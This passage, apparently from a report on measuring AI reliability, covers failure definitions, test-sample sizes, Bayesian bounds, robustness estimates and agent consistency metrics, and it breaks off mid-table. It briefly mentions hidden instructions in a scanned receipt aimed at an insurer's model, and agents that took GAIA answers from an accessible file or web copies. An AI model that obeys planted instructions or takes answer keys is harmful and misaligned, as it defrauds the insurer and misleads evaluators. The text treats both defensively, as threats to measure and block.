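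ISO (2022) describes an automatic emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. No component has broken, and the software has run as written. ISO calls the circumstances that led to the mistake a "triggering condition" and the weakness they exposed a "functional insufficiency". It notes that these ideas are particularly relevant to machine learning.

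A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, it omits an uncommon road sign. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) links insufficient specifications to the complexity of public roads, which makes gaps in the requirements likely. Performance is insufficient if the technology cannot do what the task needs, for example because a camera's range is too short or a classifier makes too many mistakes.

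The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes a process in which developers find unknown unsafe scenarios, making them known, and then change the system until those scenarios are safe. It also argues that machine learning needs numerical requirements for this work, in addition to the qualitative methods of ISO 26262.

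ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. A reliability figure involves a similar assumption, because it measures departures from the requirement and so cannot reveal a mistake in the requirement itself.

Suppose the insurer meant to exclude damage by hired electric scooters but left the exclusion out of the policy. The model approves these claims and the insurer loses money on each one, but the auditors find no failures because the decisions match the policy. Better testing against the policy would not help. Somebody has to review harmful outcomes that the definition of failure does not cover and decide whether to change the definition.

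Performance insufficiencies are easier to capture, provided the requirement describes the result. If a braking system must brake only for real obstacles, braking for a road sign is an ordinary failure under the classical definition. It would not count as a failure if the requirement were only that the software run without crashing.

### The conditions of use

The operating envelope of Pan and colleagues covers the intended users, the mix of inputs, the tools the system relies on, expected changes in context and hostile conditions. Most of these have obvious counterparts in the insurance example, but the insurer must decide which kinds of fraud to include. Claims for invented thefts are part of ordinary business, but a claimant who hides instructions to the model in a scanned receipt is attacking the software. An insurer that leaves such attacks out of the reliability figure needs a separate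 security assessment.

ISO sets a similar boundary. It leaves cybersecurity threats to another standard but includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a city. The manufacturer cannot exclude a resulting accident just because the user manual advised against that use.

After a wrong payment, the insurer could excuse the failure by deciding that the claim was unusual and therefore outside the stated conditions. To prevent this, the test of whether a claim meets the conditions must depend only on facts available before the decision, such as the type of policy and the language of the documents. The insurer should also count the claims that fall outside the conditions. If 15% do, the reliability figure covers only 85% of claims.

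### Choosing the unit of use

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between systems. Pan and colleagues analysed self-driving tests on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019, counting disengagements as failures. Waymo had 224 failures and Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so their failure rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, about one-seventh of Zoox's 0.593.

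Counting these disengagements as failures is convenient, but a disengagement need not involve a crash, and the count misses any dangerous manoeuvre during which nobody took over.

| Unit of use | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, such as a claim or query | Short, separate uses | Demands can differ greatly in length and difficulty |
| Conversation turn | Assistants whose individual replies can do harm | Turns in one conversation share a context, so their failures may be related |
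| Tool call | Agents that can do damage through their actions | Extra harmless calls lower the failure rate |
| Task-hour | Agents that work for long periods | A faster agent attempts more work in each hour |
| Mile | Vehicles | A motorway mile is easier than a city mile |
| Calendar time | Outages, ageing hardware and continuous monitoring | The rate changes with the volume of use |

Failure rates per tool call can mislead when agents make different numbers of calls per task. Suppose that two agents each delete the wrong file once in 1,000 tasks, but the first makes 10 tool calls per task and the second makes 50. The first fails on 1 call in 10,000 and the second on 1 in 50,000, so the second appears five times as reliable, although its users lose just as many files. A unit that users would recognise, such as a completed task, avoids this problem. Tool calls are more useful for finding where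 in a task an agent fails.

Calendar time suits systems whose failures are caused by the passage of time, such as ageing hardware, and systems that must be ready at every moment, such as a model that monitors a patient's heartbeat. The insurer can usefully report results in calendar time, but it is a poor measure of the model's reliability. If the number of claims doubled to 4,000 a day, wrong payments would occur every 2.5 days instead of every 5, even though the model was no worse.

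### Outages and wrong answers

Clock time is also the natural scale for the most readily available records of AI failures, the public status pages where suppliers announce problems with their services. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) calculated classical reliability figures from OpenAI's page. They reported 91 failure events between 1 May and 21 October 2024 and assigned each to a part of the system, such as software, computing or data.

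The largest group was 17 software failures in ChatGPT. Over 173 days, that gives a mean time between failures of about 10 days. Mishra and colleagues list the failure rate as 9.8 per day, but 17 failures in 173 days is 9.8 per 100 days, or about 0.1 per day. Their totals for the parts of the system also add up to 90, not 91. They describe the analysis as subjective and limited by the data, and present it as a demonstration of the method.

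The larger problem is the definition of failure. Mishra and colleagues define it as any deviation from expected performance, including incorrect outputs, but none of the failure modes they list for the 17 ChatGPT events is a wrong answer. The listed modes include surges in demand, a browser problem, excessive security checks and an unavailable voice feature. The mean time of 10 days therefore estimates how often OpenAI announced a certain kind of service problem. It also cannot be converted into a failure probability per question, because the status page did not give the number of questions.

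Other incident records also focus on service failures. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in language-model services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Engineers need this information to keep a service running, but it is little help in estimating how often the answers are right.

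Even for outages, the choice between counting disruptions and adding up their hours can change which provider appears more reliable. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI service disruptions, covers January 2025 to October 2026. Among disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day, it lists 303 for Anthropic, totaling 838 hours, and 175 for OpenAI, totaling 887 hours. OpenAI had slightly more hours of disruption despite having far fewer disruptions because each lasted longer on average.

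Availability, or uptime, is the share of time a service is running. Musa and Williams calculate it from the failure rate and the time to recover. A system that fails once in 10 hours and takes half an hour to restore is down about 5% of the time, so its availability is about 95%. The calculation includes only failures that stop the system.

With 99.9% uptime, the insurer's model is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At the target failure rate, it makes about 6 wrong payments in that month. If a change in the policy wording raised the failure rate to 1 in 100, the model would make about 600 wrong payments, and its uptime would still be 99.9%. An outage would reduce the number of wrong payments, because the model cannot approve claims while it is down. A customer needs to know both the uptime and the failure rate, since a correct model is no use when it is unavailable.

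### From a failure rate to a month without failures

The insurer may want to know how likely the model is to get through a month without a wrong payment. If claims fail independently, the earlier formula for n demands, R(n) = (1 − p)^n, gives this probability. A 30-day month has 60,000 claims, so with p at the target of 0.0001, R(60,000) is about 0.0025, or 0.25%. A model that is right 99.99% of the time would therefore have a month without a wrong payment about once in 33 years. For a 90% chance of such a month, the model could fail on no more than about 1 claim in 570,000.

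The formula assumes independence. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider this reasonable when demands are rare and both the system and its surroundings return to their starting state between them. The assumption is more doubtful for other systems. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row, and a program's first failure can corrupt its memory and cause more failures. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, complained that much of the literature on software reliability did not take correlated failures seriously.

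The insurer's claims are unlikely to be independent. Suppose its policies cover storm damage but exclude floods, and the model sometimes confuses the two. Many claims that invite this confusion will arrive together after a severe storm, and there may be none in quiet months.

Salako and Zhao represent clustering with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It adds one quantity, c, the probability that a demand fails if the one before it failed. Failures then come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − c). To keep the overall share of failures at p, a new run must start after a success with probability p(1 − c)/(1 − p). The chance of n demands without a failure is therefore

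R(n) = (1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − c)/(1 − p)]^(n − 1).

If c equals p, an earlier failure makes no difference and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If c is 11/12, wrong payments come in runs that average 12. The insurer still makes 6 wrong payments a month on average, but its chance of a month without any rises from 0.25% to 61%. Real storm claims would arrive mixed with others, so the runs would have gaps, but the effect on the chance of a month without wrong payments would be similar.

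Clustering also turns a month without failures from strong evidence that the model is better than its target into very weak evidence. If claims were independent, a model that only just met the target would almost never have such a month, but with runs of 12 it would have one more often than not.

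## Estimating the chance of failure per use from tests

The insurer wants evidence that its model makes at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000 claims. It can draw claims at random, let the model decide them and have auditors check every decision. It has to choose how many claims to audit and what to conclude from the result.

### The zero-failure bound

If failures are independent, the chance of n claims without a failure is (1 − p)^n, as before. The insurer wants n to be large enough that an unacceptable model would probably fail at least once. Engineers often accept a 5% risk that such a model passes, which they call 95% confidence. The number of claims then follows from

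(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.0001, n is 29,956, or about 15 days of claims. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so a target ten times stricter needs a test ten times as long.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the target, a test of this length would end without a failure at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the probability that the model meets the target, which also depends on how reliable the model was thought likely to be before the test.

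Models that meet the requirement often fail the test too. A model with half the permitted failure rate, 1 in 20,000, has a 22% chance of processing 29,956 claims without a failure. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a model that fails about once in 584,000 claims.

The insurer can allow for a failure by auditing more claims. A test that permits one failure needs about 47,400 claims, or 24 days, and a test that permits two needs about 63,000. The insurer must decide how many failures to permit before the test starts, because extending the test after a failure gives the model a second way to pass. If the insurer plans the shorter test and extends it to 47,400 claims only after seeing a failure, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 claims has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

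If the developers repair the model after a failure, the count starts again, because a test supports claims only about the version tested (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

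Auditing 29,956 claims at 10 minutes each takes about 5,000 hours. Auditors can also miss wrong payments. If they notice only four in five, the insurer needs to audit about 37,400 claims without detecting a failure to support the same conclusion.

### Drawing the sample from real use

The calculation assumes that the test claims follow the operational profile. Suppose that storm claims make up 2% of a year's claims and the model fails on 1 in 100 of them and 1 in 50,000 of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 4,550, more than twice the target. The model has a 55% chance of passing if the insurer audits every claim from a calm fortnight, but only about a 1 in 700 chance if the insurer draws the same number of claims at random from the whole year.

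A sample spread over the year also reduces the effect of clustering. If wrong payments came in runs that averaged 12, a model exactly at the target would have a 78% chance of processing 29,956 consecutive claims without a wrong payment. The insurer would need about 360,000 consecutive claims, or 180 days, to reduce that chance to 5%. Claims drawn at random from a year are rarely neighbours, so a run of failures is less likely to be missed entirely or to put many failures in one sample. However, the sample covers only that year, and the next may have more storms.

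Littlewood and Strigini say that building a representative test is not always easy, but that engineers have done it in realistic industrial conditions and confirmed the predictions in later use.

Simple random sampling is inefficient if most failures come from a small group of demands. The insurer can audit more storm claims than their share and correct for this afterwards:

p = 0.02 × (failure rate on storm claims) + 0.98 × (failure rate on other claims).

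*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two refinements of this idea for neural networks. Li and colleagues use information from the network to divide the inputs into groups. Guerriero and colleagues favour inputs that the network is likely to misclassify, but still obtain an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

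### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

A test of 30,000 claims is feasible, but some systems have much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. If its failure rate is constant, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would be weak evidence of the rate.

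Testing takes less time for a system that receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that the tester must also check whether each answer is right.

For a learned model, checking the answers is usually harder than running the tests. Copies of the weights are identical, so a company can run thousands of tests at once. But a target of 1 failure in a billion demands requires about 3 billion representative demands with checked answers. If each answer took 10 minutes to check, the work would occupy 250,000 people for a year.

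Such targets are not necessarily excessive. Littlewood and Strigini examine the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing that a system has met the requirement is difficult, however. Repeatedly repairing the system does not remove this difficulty, because later faults tend to be rarer and take longer to find.

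According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

Self-driving cars present the same problem, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock studied in 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the zero-failure formula, a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. In another example from the RAND study, which allowed for fatalities during testing, it would take about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% lower than human drivers'.

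By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, about 7% of the 275 million required, and over 10 billion miles in simulation. The 275 million miles must contain no fatality, and the system and its conditions of use must stay materially the same throughout. Companies normally update their cars during testing and move them into new areas, so a fleet's lifetime mileage combines evidence about many configurations. Simulated miles count only to the extent that the simulation reproduces what happens on the road.

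### Adding what engineers already know

Test results are seldom the only evidence of reliability. The insurer may have conventional software that blocks payments on certain excluded policies, and engineers may have good reason to trust it. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results. The engineer starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

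The difficulty is that a complete prior requires a probability for every possible rate. Few engineers can justify one, and with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on the choice. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to tests with failures, requires only two statements:

- The failure rate is at or below a demanding engineering goal, ε, with probability θ.
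- The failure rate is certainly no lower than some tiny limit, because nothing is perfect.

Many prior distributions satisfy both statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the test, that the model meets its target p. If the test has no failures, this worst case has only two possible failure rates. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, so the model only just meets the goal. Otherwise the rate is just above p, which makes a bad model as hard as possible to detect. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the model meets the target is at least

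θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the insurer is 90% confident before the test that the model fails at most once in a million claims. The odds that the model is this reliable are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by only about 2.1. About 7,500 claims without a failure are enough, because a model that fails once in a million claims would pass that test 99% of the time, while a barely unacceptable model would pass it only 47% of the time.

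The next table gives the number of claims needed for other starting points. The last column also assumes that no such model could fail less often than once in 10 million claims.

| Initial confidence in the goal of 1 in a million | Claims needed with no failures | Claims needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 | 76,600 |
| 50% | 29,700 | 98,600 |
| 10% | 51,900 | 120,600 |

With an initial confidence of 50%, the insurer needs about as many failure-free claims as in the classical test. The more confident it is at the start, the fewer claims it needs. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. If engineers are 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

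A single failure greatly changes the result, because a nearly perfect model would be very unlikely to produce one. At 90% initial confidence, one wrong payment means the insurer must test ten times as many claims, well above the 47,400 in the classical calculation. The method also cannot support a conclusion that the failure rate is below the goal, however many claims the model handles without a failure, because the insurer has stated no belief about rates that low.

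The savings depend on whether the insurer can justify the 90%. Choosing θ because the model seems impressive replaces test evidence with opinion. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting the figure with simulations, the record of similar systems and verification of simple safety mechanisms that do not rely on machine learning.

Tests of earlier versions also provide some evidence, but less than one might expect. Suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and its maker releases a new version. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are 99% confident, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million fatality-free miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the engineers had a strong prior belief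 about the old version's safety but have stated only how confident they are that the new one is no worse. A company that relies on a supplier's language model may face this situation with each update.

The method is conservative only if its description of failures is adequate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Separating these two types of failure in the analysis makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but can make a very large difference after one failure. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An analysis that separates the types then requires about 10 trillion more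 correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that combines them.

That result also requires evidence that neither type of failure can be rarer than a stated limit. Without it, further successes cannot restore 95% confidence in that example, however many there are. The insurer should therefore record which kind of error the model made, because a log that marks decisions only as right or wrong can lead to an optimistic conclusion even when the method is cautious.

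Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption of independence. If an assessor has any doubt about it, worst-case confidence rises at first as the failure-free run grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run can result from benign conditions, such as a year without storms, as well as from a good model. The less the assessor doubts independence, the longer the ordinary calculation remains a good approximation.

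### Dividing the inputs into cells

The methods described so far treat a model as a black box and count its failures. A classifier can fail on an image that differs only slightly from one it labels correctly. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines tests of this weakness with the operational profile to estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input.

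Their main example is a classifier that assigns each point in a square to one of two classes. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Divide the square into cells.** The closest two data points with different labels are about 0.004 apart, on a square with sides of length 1. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a grid of 250 by 250 cells, each with sides of 0.004, so that all points in a cell should have the same correct label.
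2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** They place a smooth bump over every data point and add the bumps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height of the total over a cell gives its share of future inputs.
3. **Estimate the failure rate in each cell.** They draw random points inside the cell, run the classifier on them and count the wrong labels. The correct label comes from the data points in the cell. If the cell is empty, they use the classifier's own most common answer. If the cell contains points with different labels, they assume that the classifier always fails there.
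4. **Combine the cells.** They multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of inputs and add the results.

The last step uses the formula

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i,

where λ is the probability of misclassification per input, Op_i is the share of inputs in cell i, and λ_i is the failure rate there. This is the weighted sum from the storm example, with 62,500 groups instead of two.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

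| Dataset | Error rate on the test set | Average failure rate of the cells | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it therefore raises the estimated chance of failure from 0.30% to 0.49%. An unweighted robustness score would have overstated the classifier's reliability.

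The result for sparse points is harder to accept. If the data represent future use, as the method assumes, the ordinary test error of 8% directly estimates the failure rate, yet the cell method gives a tenth of that. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the robustness of classifiers trained on simple points. The treatment of empty cells may also contribute. The method labels an empty cell by the classifier's own vote, so if the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no failures there.

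The published confidence limits also look too narrow. For the main example, the upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The stated formula gives that limit only if the listed variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%. Either way, the limit accounts only for random error in the estimates, not for the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

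### The problem of many dimensions

An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, one per pixel, whereas a point in a square has two. Dividing each pixel's range into 250 parts would produce about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ cells. No computer could test them all, and almost every cell would be empty.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10. They divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the cells where they expected the most use, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the reported speeds, this took about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR10. They still had to test robustness in the original images. They gave no confidence limits for either dataset.

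An engineer could assume that the classifier always fails in the untested cells. This would not underestimate failures there, but if those cells received even 1% of inputs, the estimated failure rate would be at least 1%. Assuming that the untested cells fail at the average rate of the tested ones would give a lower estimate, but rare inputs may be harder than common ones.

The image results also depend on what the tester considers normal variation. The method assumes every small change within a cell is equally likely, but real photographs vary in lighting, angle and focus, which change many pixels together. If the random changes in the test seldom occur in service, the 23% estimate for CIFAR10 is not the failure rate a user would experience.

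Dong and colleagues extended the method and applied it to simulated underwater vehicles, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application. The method still works best for inputs with few dimensions and a sensible measure of distance. It would be difficult to use for the insurer's documents because two claims with different correct answers may differ by a single character. For example, changing one digit in the date of a loss can move the loss outside the policy period. Auditing randomly chosen claims would be simpler and require fewer assumptions.

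### Stress tests and accelerated tests

The heat tests that hardware engineers use rely on a physical law. For many chemical processes, the Arrhenius equation gives the increase in speed between absolute temperatures T₁ and T₂:

acceleration factor = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)].

E is the energy needed to start the reaction, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. If E is 0.5 electronvolts, the equation gives the factor of 133 in the earlier NIST example. An engineer can then treat 1,000 hours in the oven as about 133,000 hours of normal use, provided the heat has not introduced a different kind of failure.

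Pan and colleagues, drawing on work by Hong and colleagues, list three ways to accelerate tests of AI systems. A tester can use the system more often, give it harder inputs, or impose difficult conditions such as bad weather or a faulty tool. These methods support different conclusions.

Increasing the rate of use is a valid way to speed up testing of a model with frozen weights. The insurer can replay a year of claims in a day, and the result estimates the ordinary failure rate as long as the claims are representative and each one starts from the same state as in service. This saves calendar time but doesn't reduce the number of claims needed.

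Testing with harder inputs and conditions changes the operational profile. If model A fails on 20% of badly blurred receipts and model B on 10%, model A may still be more reliable on clear ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails when particular, non-obvious combinations of events occur, rather than when an identifiable stress becomes too high. The failure rate may rise smoothly with blur over the tested range, but no equivalent of the Arrhenius equation justifies extrapolating to clear receipts.

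A stress test can help estimate the failure rate in service if the tester knows how often the stress occurs. If 1 receipt in 1,000 is badly blurred and the model makes a wrong payment on 5% of those, blur accounts for 1 wrong payment in 20,000 claims, which is half the insurer's allowance. The insurer still has to measure the failure rate on the other 99.9% of claims. For the estimate to hold, the blur in the test must also resemble the blur in customers' photographs.

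Researchers use a similar correction when they simulate rare traffic situations. They make dangerous events more common, then weight the results by how often those events occur on real roads. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically require detailed data, complete prior distributions or validated simulations. Hong and colleagues describe a study by Fremont and colleagues that compared simulated driving tests with tests on a track. On the track, the vehicle behaved unsafely in 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation and safely in 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation. The simulator was useful for finding scenarios to try, but its failure rate would have been a poor estimate of the track's.

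When the frequency of a stress is unknown, the tester can still use the results to find weaknesses and check safeguards. For example, a company could report before deployment that the model misread 12 of 100 blurred receipts and referred 10 of those 12 to a clerk. These results do not give the chance that the model will fail on the next claim. Pan and colleagues say that faults constructed by researchers need confirmation from field observations before they can support estimates of failure rates.

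### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to find an input that makes a model fail. In one type, the attacker takes an input that the model handles correctly and searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. Hong and colleagues show an image of a horse that a model labels as a deer once slight noise is added.

The zero-failure bound relies on demands arriving independently of where the model is weak. An attacker violates this assumption by searching for those weaknesses and deliberately sending inputs that trigger them.

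Suppose a certain wording on a receipt always causes a wrong payment but occurs in only 1 in 10 million ordinary claims. An audit of 29,956 claims would almost certainly miss it. If a fraudster discovers it and submits 50 such claims a day, the model fails on 50 of 2,050 daily claims, or 2.4%. That is 244 times the target, although the model has not changed and the audit was correct about ordinary claims.

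Randomness in a model's answers can help an attacker. If a fraudulent claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who submits it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being paid at least once.

Hong and colleagues' disturbance formula can describe past attacks, and the insurer can include familiar kinds of fraud in its operational profile as long as their frequency and methods remain stable. But the arrival rate of attacks may depend on the failure probability. Once an attack works, the attacker has a reason to repeat it and may tell others, so last year's rate is weak evidence about next year's.

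An engineer can sometimes prove that a model gives the same answer for every input within a small, stated distance of a particular input. The proof holds no matter who chooses the input. Dong and colleagues note that such methods scale poorly to large models and inputs. They prefer to measure the proportion of nearby inputs that cause an error, arguing that complete robustness is unnecessary and unrealistic and that every practical application accepts some risk.

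The argument is convincing for natural variation, such as random noise in a camera, but much weaker for attacks. If one nearby input in a billion causes an error, random noise will almost never produce that input, but an attacker who can search efficiently may find it in minutes.

For systems too large for a proof, a company can report how much effort testers spent attacking them. It might state that five specialists with access to the model's answers, but not its weights, spent 200 hours and submitted 50,000 claims without obtaining a wrong payment. This is evidence that the system can resist attackers with similar skill, access and time, but it does not give the probability that the next attack will fail, and a new technique could make it obsolete.

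The insurer can also limit the damage without predicting what attackers will do. Suppose separate, conventional software refuses any automatic payment above $5,000 and stops automatic payments once they reach $2 million in a day. If that software works and the model cannot change it, no wording on a receipt can make automatic payments exceed these limits. The insurer can report the limits alongside the failure rate for ordinary claims.

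## Measuring how consistently and predictably a model behaves

Suppose the insurer runs two agents many times on ten difficult test claims, and each agent decides 80% of them correctly on average. The steady agent always gets the same eight claims right and the same two wrong, while the erratic agent gets each claim right in 80% of its runs.

The two agents are equally accurate, but the steady one is much easier to manage. If both its errors concerned flood damage, the insurer could send all flood claims to a clerk. The erratic agent's errors follow no such pattern, and it might pay one customer and refuse another with the same claim.

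Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

A task's score is 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.36.

Consistency doesn't affect an agent's chance of deciding a series of unrelated claims correctly. If new claims were as difficult as the test claims, either agent would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting the next five right, because that chance depends only on the average failure rate. Consistency matters when the same claim comes back. If each agent attempts every test claim five times, the steady agent gets 80% of the claims right on all five attempts, while the erratic agent can expect to do so for only 33%.

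### Every attempt or any attempt

These last two percentages are values of pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Both equal ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but as k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. For the erratic agent, pass@5 is 99.97%.

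pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a set of automatic tests for a computer program. It would flatter an agent that decides insurance claims, because the customer receives one decision and nobody chooses the best of five.

To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task m times and counts the successes, c. The estimates are the proportions of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, or at least one success:

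pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. Some testers instead raise the observed success rate to the power k, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does. This shortcut gives high results when there are few runs. For the erratic agent, five runs per task would give an average estimate of 48% for pass^5, well above the true 33%.

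Real agents fall between the steady and erratic extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had an accuracy of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of solving each task had been 34.4%, its pass^5 would have been below 0.5%, so it must have solved some tasks almost always and others rarely or never.

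### Twelve metrics and 15 models

Outcome consistency is one of the twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues use to score consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

| Dimension | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between two runs' shares of each action type |
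| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ ordinary accuracy, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change ÷ ordinary accuracy, up to 1 |
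| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ ordinary accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
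| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that have one |

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several facts. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

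Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next fragment of text, was set to zero where possible. Runs can still differ at this setting because rounding errors vary with how the hardware groups its calculations. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then develop different strategies.

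Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, describes two corrections since the first draft. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task 0 if its five runs disagreed at all, so scores from the draft are not comparable with current ones. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in an accessible folder or from copies of the benchmark on the web, and it blocked both routes.

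### Consistency

An agent can take the same actions in a different order from run to run. Suppose one run looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund, and another checks the policy first. The two runs score 1 for their mix of actions because it is identical. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so they score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order. On GAIA, the 15 agents scored between 0.71 and 0.90 for their mix of actions and between 0.53 and 0.79 for order. When the order varies, it is harder for an auditor to check how an agent works, even if its results are right.

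The next table shows GAIA scores for five of the models. The scores come from three Princeton pages, *Provider* (on Google's models), *Agent* (on GPT-5.5) and *Benchmark* (on GAIA).

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Order of actions | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
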